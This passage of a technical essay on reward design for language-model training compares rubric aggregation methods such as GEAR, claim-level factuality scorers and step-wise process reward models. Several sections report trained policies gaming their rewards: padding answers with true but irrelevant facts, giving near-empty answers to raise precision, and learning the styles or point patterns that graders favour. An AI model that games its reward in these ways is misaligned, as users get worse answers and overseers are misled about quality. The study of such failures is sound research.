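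Penalties can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rubric is meant to deduct 5 points for medical advice without a caveat about uncertainty, but the criterion says only "Gives no caveat about medical uncertainty". The user asks what the letters ECG stand for. A good answer gives no medical advice and needs no caveat, so the judge correctly marks the caveat as missing. If the answer earns all 10 positive points, its reward is $(10-5)/10 = 0.5$. An answer that also tells the user to consult a doctor gets 1.0. GRPO then shifts the model away from the better answer and toward the one with the needless caveat.

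The first example is a prerequisite, and the second is what Lv and colleagues call an activation.

### How GEAR discounts a criterion

GEAR keeps the separate marks but changes how much each one counts. Before training, a language model (Qwen3-8B) builds a graph of links between criteria once for each rubric, from the prompt and the criteria, without any answers. It first sorts the criteria into core requirements, helpful extras, penalties, and conditions that determine whether another criterion applies. These roles limit which links it may propose. For example, a helpful extra can't be a prerequisite for a core requirement.

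For each permitted pair, the model then decides whether the first criterion (the parent) is a condition for the second (the child), and how strict the condition is. The examples below come from the instructions for medical rubrics:

| Relation | Parent | Child | Share kept if the parent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a likely muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
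| Strong prerequisite | Explains that the potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (penalty) | 0 |

Lv and colleagues call the last column the retention factor. They chose its three values by hand and used them for every rubric. A program then removes invalid links and breaks any cycles so it can process every parent before its children. The graph stays the same for all answers to the prompt.

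During training, the judge gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. GEAR treats it as the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Starting with the criteria that have no parents, it computes a discounted score $\hat q_i$:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big[\hat q_j + \lambda_{ji}\,(1-\hat q_j)\big]$$

Here $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$, and the retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of its score that criterion $i$ keeps if parent $j$ fails. If the parent holds, which has probability $\hat q_j$, the child keeps its full score. The bracket averages these two cases.

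For the answer about the drug trial, suppose the judge gives the true report a score of 0.1 and the use of evidence a score of 0.9, and the link is a strong prerequisite. The discounted score for using the evidence is

$$0.9 \times [\,0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,] = 0.9 \times 0.28 \approx 0.25$$

A plain sum would count the child as 0.9. A hard gate would count it as 0, because the child gets no credit unless the parent passes. With two such parents, both at 0.1, GEAR would multiply by 0.28 twice and count the child as 0.07.

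The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with the discounted scores in place of the marks and the total of the positive weights as the divisor. With equal weights, the two answers about the trial no longer tie:

| Answer | Sum | GEAR | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report, used well (0.1 and 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| True report, used badly (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The discount also changes how much the policy gains by improving. Under the sum, a small improvement in either criterion of the first answer adds the same reward. Under GEAR, a more accurate report earns its own points and also restores some of the child's, so the same improvement in accuracy adds $1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.72$ times as much reward as under the sum. Better use of the false evidence adds only 0.28 times as much. A small gain in accuracy therefore adds about six times as much reward as an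 equal gain in how well the answer uses its evidence.

### Results of training

Lv and colleagues trained small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. Qwen3-8B scored the answers during training, and Qwen3-32B scored the trained models' answers to held-out prompts. The runs differed only in how they combined the criterion scores.

They used three benchmarks, each with its own rubrics. For HealthBench, they trained on 4,500 conversations and tested on 500. WritingBench covers tasks from academic papers to advertising, and they used 900 for training and 100 for testing. PLawBench covers Chinese legal practice. From its case analyses they took 200 questions for training and 50 for testing. The scores are averages over three runs, out of 100:

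| Policy | Aggregation | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard gate | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

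GEAR beat the sum by 5.5 to 8.4 points in every column, and the standard deviations between runs were below one point. In a single run with a larger policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GEAR led by 6.7 points on average. When the researchers replaced all the Qwen models that built the graphs, judged the training answers and scored the results, GEAR still led by 5.9 points.

The researchers also added GEAR to three existing methods. It raised the average score of the Qwen policy trained with the weighted sum of Gunjal and colleagues from 59.6 to 65.1, but the researchers' own plain sum had already reached 66.4 with the same policy. Without GEAR, the two ways of training on summed criteria differed by almost seven points, slightly more than the gain from GEAR. The controlled comparison is still valid, but copying only the aggregation rule may not outweigh the effects of the rest of the training set-up.

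To test whether the graph matters or whether any discount on some of the criteria would help, the researchers rewired the links at random, keeping their number and types. The Qwen policy's average fell to 65.6, slightly below its average with the plain sum. With the correct links, it reached 70.0 when all of them shared one retention factor and 72.6 with the three separate factors. Knowing which criteria depend on which accounts for 3.6 of the 6.2 points gained over the plain sum, and distinguishing strict conditions from loose ones accounts for the rest.

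How the parents were combined also mattered when a criterion had several. Using the geometric mean of the brackets instead of their product gave 70.5, using the arithmetic mean gave 69.4, and using only the best-supported parent gave 68.8. All three rules still beat the sum, possibly because most dependent criteria have only one parent.

### Why the hard gate did worse than the sum

The hard gate gives no credit for a child criterion whose parent has failed, yet it did worse than the plain sum on all three benchmarks with both policies. Lv and colleagues attribute this to judge errors. Suppose the judge gives an accurate report of the trial 0.45 because the wording is unusual, and gives an excellent use of that evidence 0.9. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 removes all the credit for using the evidence, while GEAR still gives 0.50. Judge errors also spread down the graph. If the judge wrongly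 rejects one valid criterion in ten, a criterion that depends on three others loses its points in 27 percent of the cases where it deserves them.

Even with a perfect judge, the hard gate would be flawed because it treats weak and strong prerequisites the same. Advice about warm compresses can help a patient even if the answer never names the muscle strain. GEAR keeps 60 percent of the credit for that advice, while the hard gate keeps none.

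The gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If all eight answers to a prompt fail the parent, they all get zero for the child, however much they differ on it. GEAR instead keeps those differences at a fifth of their size when the link is strong. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if nothing else varies, the differences return to full size. This helps a policy practise a later step before it has mastered an earlier one. But when every answer gets the evidence wrong, GEAR also pushes the policy towards skilful use of false evidence as strongly as the sum does. The discount redirects training only when answers in the same group differ on the parent.

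*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an AI agent, describes a case where a hard gate worked. The policy had raised its reward for good working habits while its answers got worse. Rewarding the habits only if the answer was correct stopped this. The gate used a measure of correctness with partial credit, so the policy received the habit reward often enough to learn. *What Broke & Why* recommends training on examples or easier tasks first if correctness is near zero on almost every attempt, because the gate would then withhold nearly all of the habit reward.

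*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) rewards the quality of a mathematical argument only if the solution is correct. This hard gate scored 45.7 percent on the paper's test, against 41.3 for a softer gate and 39.1 for no gate. The test appears to contain only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead is about two problems over the softer gate and three over no gate. *H²R* has only one gate, and its judge compares each solution with a complete reference solution. In the GEAR experiments, the average HealthBench rubric has about 11 links. A small model proposed these links, and a small judge marked the parent criteria without such a reference. A single gate on a well-checked outcome is much less likely to withhold credit by mistake.

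### Writing the condition into the criterion

A rubric's writer can also write the condition into the criterion itself, for instance by starting the penalty for a missing caveat with "Gives clinical advice but". Lv and colleagues tested this by inserting every prerequisite and activation from their graphs into the child criteria and then adding the marks as usual. The average score over both policies and all three benchmarks was 66.5 with the original criteria and a sum, 70.2 with the rewritten criteria and a sum, and 73.3 with the original criteria and GEAR.

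Rewriting therefore achieves a little over half of the gain without a new aggregation rule. It's the obvious first fix for a team that can't change its training code, although someone still has to find the dependencies. It probably falls short of GEAR because the judge has to check two things at once for each rewritten criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often pass such criteria when an answer meets only one part. With GEAR, the judge scores the parts separately and the scores are combined afterwards. GEAR can also give a child criterion 60 or 20 percent of its value, which is hard to write into a criterion that a judge can only mark as met or unmet.

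### Benchmarks that also add up criteria

The scores in these comparisons are the kind of sum that GEAR is meant to correct. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes HealthBench's official method, which adds up points from independently judged criteria.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is running short of oxygen. The answer loses 5 points because it doesn't give the early, clear emergency referral the case requires. It earns another 5 for being relevant and asking no unnecessary questions, so it scores 0.5.

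*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) works much the same way. It has a language model write five criteria for each task, scores the answer on each one independently from 1 to 10, and averages the scores. GEAR treats these scores as probabilities too, although 7 out of 10 for style describes how good the style is, not a 70 percent chance of something.

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It also adds up points, but some points for legal reasoning count only if the steps come in the right order. In a case about alleged copying of an image, the answer must first establish whether copyright law protects the image, because if it doesn't, there can be no infringement. An answer that goes straight to infringement gets no points for that reasoning. In the GEAR experiments, PLawBench rubrics have only four criteria on average, covering parts of the answer such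 as facts, reasoning and conclusion. Both steps of the copyright argument therefore fall inside the reasoning criterion, where the graph can't link them. The training judge is also instructed to score such sub-items independently.

GEAR's policies get a higher additive score than a policy trained on the sum, even though the sum is nearly the same quantity as the test measures. This counts in GEAR's favour. GEAR probably does better because the discount makes the policy learn basic requirements first, and meeting those makes many later criteria easier to meet. But we can't tell from these scores whether GEAR's policies write fewer skilful arguments from false evidence, because such arguments also earn points on the test.

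A blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers comes closer. Human readers preferred the GEAR policy's answer in 72.9 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, and Lv and colleagues note that this isn't the same as a domain expert checking whether the answers are factually correct.

The legal scores also suggest that all these policies learned a lot about how the benchmark awards points. Under PLawBench's own evaluation prompt, the policies trained on the plain sum averaged 68.1, and those trained with GEAR averaged 74.4. When Shi and colleagues tested 24 models on all 750 case analyses, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 68.0, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.9. The comparison is rough because the questions aren't the same. Still, training on 200 questions probably taught a small model to write the facts, statutes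 and reasoning steps that earn points under the rubrics, and probably didn't make it as good a lawyer as Claude Opus 4.5.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that the aggregation method mattered little when the criteria and the judge's marks were kept fixed. Neither adding marks up through a hierarchy nor adjusting weights for correlation consistently improved evaluation. This only partly conflicts with the GEAR results, because arranging criteria in a hierarchy doesn't necessarily make one conditional on another. A policy in training can also learn to earn more false credit than happens to occur in a fixed set of answers.

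### Measuring false credit directly

Lv and colleagues also measured how much false credit each rule allows. For links where the child's score was at least 0.5 and the parent's was below 0.5, they computed how much the child still contributed to the reward. This leakage averaged 0.092 under the sum, 0.003 under GEAR and zero under the hard gate. To check that a rule doesn't just suppress all credit, they also measured preservation, the share of the child's score that remains when both scores are at least 0.5. It was 1.00 under the sum, 0.27 under GEAR and 0.19 under the hard gate.

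The leakage test uses the same graphs and judge scores as the reward, so a method that discounts a criterion when its parent criterion fails will do well on the test even if the graph is wrong. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as a probe of the aggregation rule.

The low preservation is harder to explain. If a child has a single parent with a score of at least 0.5 and no earlier conditions, the formula keeps at least 80 percent of the child's score across a weak link, 60 percent across a strong one and 50 percent across an activation. The hard gate should keep all of it. Average preservation is 0.27, or 0.19 for the gate, so something other than that parent usually reduces the child's score.

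This is partly because the test checks one link at a time. A child may have a second parent that failed, or its parent may depend on a third criterion that failed. In either case, the test counts the pair as satisfied and records the discount as a loss, even though the discount may be right. On HealthBench, the hard gate also uses the judge's separate yes-or-no verdict, which can conflict with the probability that the test uses. Still, 70 percent of dependent criteria have only one parent, so it's surprising that such cases dominate.

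The leakage figure is also puzzling, because a child with one strong prerequisite keeps at least 20 percent of its score and one with a weak prerequisite at least 60 percent, yet GEAR's leakage is only 3.5 percent of the sum's. Most of the false credit in the test must therefore involve activations or children with several failed parents. Without a breakdown by type of link, readers can learn little from the reported 96.5 percent reduction about ordinary prerequisites with one parent, such as the true report of the trial.

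The figures are more moderate when measured against human labels. Annotators labelled 300 cases before seeing how the methods scored them. Where they judged that the condition had failed, leakage fell from 0.082 under the sum to 0.010 under GEAR. Where they judged that it held, GEAR preserved 65 percent of the child's score and the hard gate preserved 23 percent. GEAR therefore still withholds about a third of the credit that people consider deserved. Strengthening the discount reduced leakage further but lowered the Qwen policy's average benchmark score from 72.6 at the default to 68.0 at the strongest setting.

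In a separate audit, two annotators checked 180 links from the graphs. They accepted 91.7 percent as real dependencies and agreed with the type of 87.3 percent of those. So for about one link in five, either the dependency doesn't exist or its strength is wrong. That error rate is good for an 8-billion-parameter model working without supervision, and the soft discount limits the harm from a bad link. The annotators checked only links that were in the graphs, so the audit doesn't measure how many dependencies the model missed.

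### When the discount excuses the worse answer

The pregnancy example in the annotation instructions shows a flaw in how GEAR decides that a condition is absent. The penalty for recommending an unsafe drug depends on the parent criterion that the answer mentions the pregnancy, with a retention factor of zero. An answer that never mentions the pregnancy therefore gets no penalty for recommending an unsafe drug, even though the patient is still pregnant.

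If mentioning the pregnancy earns 5 points, recommending the unsafe drug loses 8, and the judge marks both without error, an answer that does both gets $5 - 8 = -3$. An answer that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy gets 0, because the penalty never activates, whereas the plain sum would give it −8. In this case GEAR removes a warranted penalty and rewards the policy for not mentioning the danger.

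This happens because the judge marks every criterion as a property of the answer, even conditions that describe the patient. The method works as intended when the condition describes the answer, as "gives clinical advice" does. Prerequisites can cause the same problem because GEAR also allows a core requirement to be a parent of a penalty, so an answer that fails the requirement gets a smaller penalty. It is unknown how often this happens in the actual graphs, but pregnancy, age and allergies are common reasons for medical penalties.

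*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, instead ties some requirements to events in the task. Such a requirement applies only after the simulated user has sent a specified message or taken a specified action, so the agent can't escape it by failing to mention the event. A medical rubric could similarly use the patient's message to decide, before training, which penalties apply.

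### Relations that the graph can't express

In GEAR, a parent can only reduce a child's contribution or leave it unchanged. Lv and colleagues list several relations that don't fit this form, including a choice between alternatives. Suppose a recommended treatment makes sense if the answer establishes either of two diagnoses. If both are strong prerequisites and the answer establishes only one, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the treatment criterion keeps $0.92 \times 0.28$, or 26 percent of its score, when it should keep nearly all of it.

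GEAR can't represent mutual exclusion either. Booking the 9:00 train should reduce the value of booking the 9:00 flight, but in GEAR, satisfying a parent criterion never lowers the child's score. An itinerary with both bookings still gets the highest reward.

GEAR's graph can't contain cycles, so it can't make the palace's latitude and longitude each depend on the other. GEAR has to drop one of the two links. If it keeps the longitude as a strong prerequisite for the latitude, an answer with only the latitude falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but an answer with only the longitude still earns 0.5. The policy would probably learn to give one coordinate alone, and which one depends on the link the program happens to delete.

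One limitation of GEAR is that links can be missing. After the program checks the proposed links, 8 percent of the HealthBench rubrics, 21 percent of the WritingBench rubrics and 29 percent of the PLawBench rubrics have none left. For these rubrics, GEAR gives the same reward as the sum. Some of them may contain no dependencies, but a condition can also be missing from the graph because no criterion states it. For example, if no criterion asks whether the answer gives clinical advice, the caveat penalty can't be made to depend on that condition. Even with every link in place, an answer can make up for a failed core criterion with points from criteria that don't depend on it.

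*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph that allows more kinds of rule than GEAR's. It turns a rubric into a small program that can combine marks, cap the total or veto it. For example, the program can combine the marks for factual accuracy and completeness, then cap the result if the answer is unsafe, so that later points cannot raise it again. Like GEAR, the method builds the graph before it receives any answers and rejects cycles. An automatic check confirms that the program can run, but not that it expresses what the rubric's writer meant.

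Chen and colleagues have used these graphs only to evaluate answers. On four datasets, the graph-based scores were identical to the reference scores 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points more often than the scores of a judge given the rubric as ordinary text. But on two of those datasets, their rank correlation with the reference scores was lower than that judge's. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so matching the reference scores exactly more often wouldn't necessarily make a better reward.

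## True statements that add up to a false story

GEAR changes a reward only when a criterion fails and others depend on it, so it leaves the reward unchanged for a text that passes every check. Such a text can still be false as a whole. The clearest examples come from research on factual accuracy, where automatic scorers split a text into small claims and check them one at a time.

### Each claim becomes a criterion

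Most of these scorers follow FActScore, from 2023. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe how it works. A language model splits a text $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A second model checks each fact against passages from Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports:

$$\text{FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported}]$$

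This is additive scoring with equal weights, and each claim is a criterion. Unlike rubric criteria, these come from the text itself. A text that makes fewer claims is therefore scored on fewer criteria, and leaving something out never fails a criterion.

Chiang and Lee show that a biography can get a perfect score while describing a person who never existed. Llama 2 wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined the birth date of a swimmer born in 1936 with the death date of another Dick Hanley, from American football, who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography scores 100 percent.

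Their corrected scorer, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against that person's page. They tested it on biographies for 500 names that several people share. When human annotators applied the method, two open models scored 8 to 16 percent lower than under FActScore. The score of one biography, which mixed three men called John Hemming, fell from 100 to 71 percent. This is still high for a biography of a man who doesn't exist, because the new score is also an average.

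### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark in which the order of events makes a text false. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the two break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version keeps each statement true but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts to Amy.

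MontageLie has 1,303 items based on transcripts of television series and on literary texts. The sources average about 4,200 words, and their summaries, which serve as the true versions, average about 260. GPT-4o-mini lists each summary's events in chronological order, and a program shuffles the list. GPT-4o-mini then writes the false version by adding the events one at a time in the shuffled order. It is instructed to present each event as happening after the previous ones, but without transitional phrases such as "next". Readers therefore mostly infer the false chronology from the order in which the story presents the events.

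The four difficulty levels depend on the share of event pairs that the shuffle reverses. A story with ten events has 45 pairs:

| Level | Share of pairs reversed | Reversed pairs among ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 36–40 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 25–29 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 3–6 |

The extreme lies are the hardest to detect because they stay closest to the truth. The benchmark also contains paraphrases that tell the true story in another way, for instance with a flashback. These count as true, so a scorer can't succeed just by comparing sentence positions. Two annotators checked 200 of the lies and found that, at every level, at least 96 percent changed the meaning of the summary and at least 98 percent left the events intact.

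### Why the score cannot beat chance

Suppose a true story and a false one contain the same claims $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in different orders, and a checker gives each claim a verdict $v_i$. A claim-by-claim score has the form

$$s = f\big(\{(a_1,v_1),\dots,(a_n,v_n)\}\big)$$

The set in the brackets has no order, so both stories get the same score whatever $f$ is, just as the two sets of fuse instructions did.

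Zheng and colleagues measure success with the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true text scores higher than a randomly chosen lie, with a tie counting as half. If every lie scores the same as the summary it came from, the two groups have identical scores and the AUC-ROC is exactly 50 percent. FActScore averaged 50.45 percent and stayed between 49.65 and 51.06 percent at all four levels. It tended to give high scores to both true texts and lies. Better fact-checking wouldn't help, because the claims in the lies are true.

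The argument holds only if no single claim states the order of events. "Mike hit Amy after she went out with John" is a single claim that does, and it is false. A scorer that checks whole sentences might catch some lies of this kind, and two such scorers, AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, reached 56.6 and 55.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that checking larger units helped. But both scorers did about equally well at every level of difficulty, and a scorer that detected the wrong order should do much better on the easy lies. ROUGE, which only measures overlap in wording, also scored about 54 percent at every level. The few points above chance probably come from differences in wording between the original summaries and the machine-written lies.

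### Reading the whole text

A judge that reads the source and the whole text at least has access to the order. Zheng and colleagues asked several language models to rate each text's consistency with its source from 1 to 5. The best, GPT-4o-mini, was far from reliable, averaging 64.23 percent. It did better on the easy lies than on the extreme ones, so it apparently detected some of the reordering.

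The instructions may partly explain the poor results. Under them, a text is consistent if it contains only statements the source entails, and the judge should penalise invented facts. They don't cover order, so a judge that followed them literally would give most of the lies full marks. A five-point scale also produces many ties. The judges were small or are now dated, so the results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Still, giving a judge the whole text doesn't ensure that it checks how the parts relate, which is also a concern for whole-list scoring in training.

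### Scoring the order of events

DoveScore, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, has three steps. A language model first sorts the text's claims into events, such as a resignation, and descriptive facts, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It then checks each claim against the source. Finally, it puts the correct events in chronological order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text. The score is

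$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are events, $S_E$ is the share of events that are correct, and $S_D$ is the share of descriptive facts that are correct. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the text reverses. If a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all correct, but reverses half of the event pairs, it scores $0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$, while its FActScore would be 1.

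| Scorer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points, but it beats a simple rating of the whole text by the same model, GPT-4o-mini, by only one point, and it does slightly worse on the extreme lies. DoveScore's errors come from the model's mistakes in the three steps, not from the formula. Without those mistakes, every true summary would score 1 and every lie less than 1, so the result would be 100 percent. The hard part is probably working out the order of events from thousands of words of dialogue or fiction, and Zheng and colleagues also single out the sorting step as needing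 more research.

The order score counts every pair of events equally, a weakness that better sorting wouldn't fix. A summary with 20 events has 190 pairs. If Mike's violence and Amy's outing are next to each other in the list, swapping them shifts the blame but lowers the order score by only about half a percent, the same as swapping two adjacent scenes that are unrelated.

DoveScore also misses omissions. A summary that never mentions Mike's violence can still score 1, because everything it mentions is correct and in order. To catch omissions, a scorer needs a list of what the text should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds such a list from documents retrieved for the question. It measures how much of the list an answer covers and how many of the answer's claims the documents support.

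In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) present GAMUT, a benchmark that scores a process with one check for each step and another for the order of the steps. The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. A contradiction subtracts two points and counts as two checks in the divisor. Suppose an answer names all five required steps in the wrong order. If the judge marks the order check as missing, the answer scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the judge marks it as contradicted, the answer scores $(5-2)/(5+2)$, or 0.43, so the wrong order can lower the score far more than failing one item on a checklist usually does.

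Misleading emphasis would not lower any of these scores. A summary could spend ten sentences on Amy's outing and one on Mike's violence, with every fact present, correct and in order.

### Keeping claims connected

Later scorers model more of the relations around a claim, though usually not the order of events. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) links claims to retrieved passages, and passages to each other, in a probabilistic graph. In one example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, and the claim has a 32 percent probability of being true. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59 percent. Linking passages helps when sources disagree. But the order-blindness argument still applies, because the graph doesn't link claims to each other and the final score is still the share of claims that are more likely true than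 false.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps details of time, place, cause and sequence attached to the claim they modify. It splits a claim about the population of France in 2026, excluding overseas departments, into a core statement and two qualifiers. Each of the three counts as a unit, so an answer with only the year wrong still gets credit for the other two. With the paper's main model, TriQua's scores for 157 biographies had a correlation of 0.893 with human scores, compared with 0.878 for VeriScore, which keeps such details inside a single claim.

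TriQua could catch a sentence that explicitly says Mike became violent after Amy's outing. It would have trouble with MontageLie, where the wording usually leaves the order implicit. Partial credit can also be too high, since a true event with a false cause still earns half its points. The correlation with human scores doesn't test for either problem, because those scores are also shares of supported facts.

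A chain of reasoning can also fail because a link between true statements is missing. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The answer names the guitarist, Steve Stevens, and one of his albums, then says that Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group without connecting Stevens to that label.

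The LogicScore method checks an answer for a chain of statements, linked by shared names, that leads from the question to the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.85 percent on citation accuracy, but LogicScore found a complete chain in only 59 to 86 percent of its answers, depending on the benchmark. Some of the gaps may come from errors by the language model that extracts the statements, and a complete chain doesn't prove that the reasoning is valid.

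In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no general criterion for when splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. They caution that this shows only that the works they surveyed contain none, and they propose stating such a criterion in a formal logic and testing existing splitters against it.

They also discuss an objection that matters for MontageLie. A text can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. Even a splitting method that preserved the truth of every sentence might therefore lose the false impression the sentences create together.

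### What models learn from claim-level rewards

MontageLie tests evaluators and doesn't train a policy, so it doesn't show that training makes models tell stories in a misleading order. A reward that ignores order wouldn't discourage this or directly encourage it, since both orders earn the same reward. Such a reward does encourage a policy to choose claims that are easy to get right, and several studies have trained models on rewards of this type.

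Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward based on VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the full reward is

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu R$$

The first term is roughly the share of claims that are correct, and the second rewards detail. $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the whole answer to one from a reference model, and otherwise 0. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is against the untrained model:

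| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail is the best of the first three when measured by its claims, but the judge preferred the untrained model's answers almost two-thirds of the time. The researchers found that the trained model added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

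Adding the relevance term with a weight of only 0.1 raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 percent and lowered precision by 1.6 points. A summed score can therefore limit this kind of padding if one of its terms compares whole answers. But the padding returned when the researchers gave detail more weight, because the extra facts could again make up for lost relevance.

A reproduction casts some doubt on the size of the gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including this one, and compared them on common benchmarks. None improved substantially on the untrained model. But they trained this method for about a tenth of the original number of steps, so the result doesn't refute the original gains.

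They confirmed that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. However, a relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of the trained model's. The model evidently didn't learn to add more filler during the short training run, even though filler raised the reward.

Policies can also raise their precision by saying very little. One of the other methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4 percent, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same evasive strategy. Its researchers tried rewarding answers for the number of claims they made relative to the original model's answer, which made the answers longer but didn't resolve the conflict between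 accuracy and detail.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared a claim-level reward, VeriScore, with an all-or-nothing reward. For the all-or-nothing reward, a verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9 to 40.6 percent with VeriScore and to 37.5 percent with the all-or-nothing reward. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the overall quality of answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

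The all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to pad answers, because more true statements can't raise a reward that is already 1, while each extra claim risks reducing it to 0. On biographies, the trained model cut its claims from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer but kept almost all the correct ones, 8.6 of 8.8. With a weak KL penalty, the same incentive led the policy to write short, uninformative answers.

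Quality still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, so the format of the reward wasn't the only thing that mattered. It also fell when the whole-answer verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10, because the policy learned which styles the verifier rated highly. The best results came from checking the whole answer and giving a strict verdict. A verifier that does this could also reject a false order of events if the documents contradicted it, but the researchers didn't test this.

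## Mathematical solutions rewarded step by step

Each step of a mathematical solution builds on earlier ones, so one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. A model that checks each step can find the error. But if training then adds up the step scores, the correct steps can outweigh the wrong one, much as easy criteria outweigh a missed decision in a medical rubric.

### What a process reward model scores

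A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) defines it as a model that reads the problem $x$ and the steps $y_1,\dots,y_t$ and estimates the probability that step $t$ is correct. Training labels are expensive. According to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025), the most widely used set took 800,000 human labels to cover just 12,000 problems.

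Because a PRM reads the earlier steps, it can mark a step wrong for not following from them. A rubric judge that sees one criterion at a time can't do this. In the formulation of Gadetsky and colleagues, the probability that a solution of $T$ steps contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r(c_t = 1 \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

where $c_t = 1$ means that step $t$ is correct. This is the product from all-must-hold scoring, with probabilities in place of yes-or-no marks. If eight steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the product is 0.05, but the average is 0.89. The step scores therefore still contain the dependency between steps, and training loses it only by adding or averaging them.

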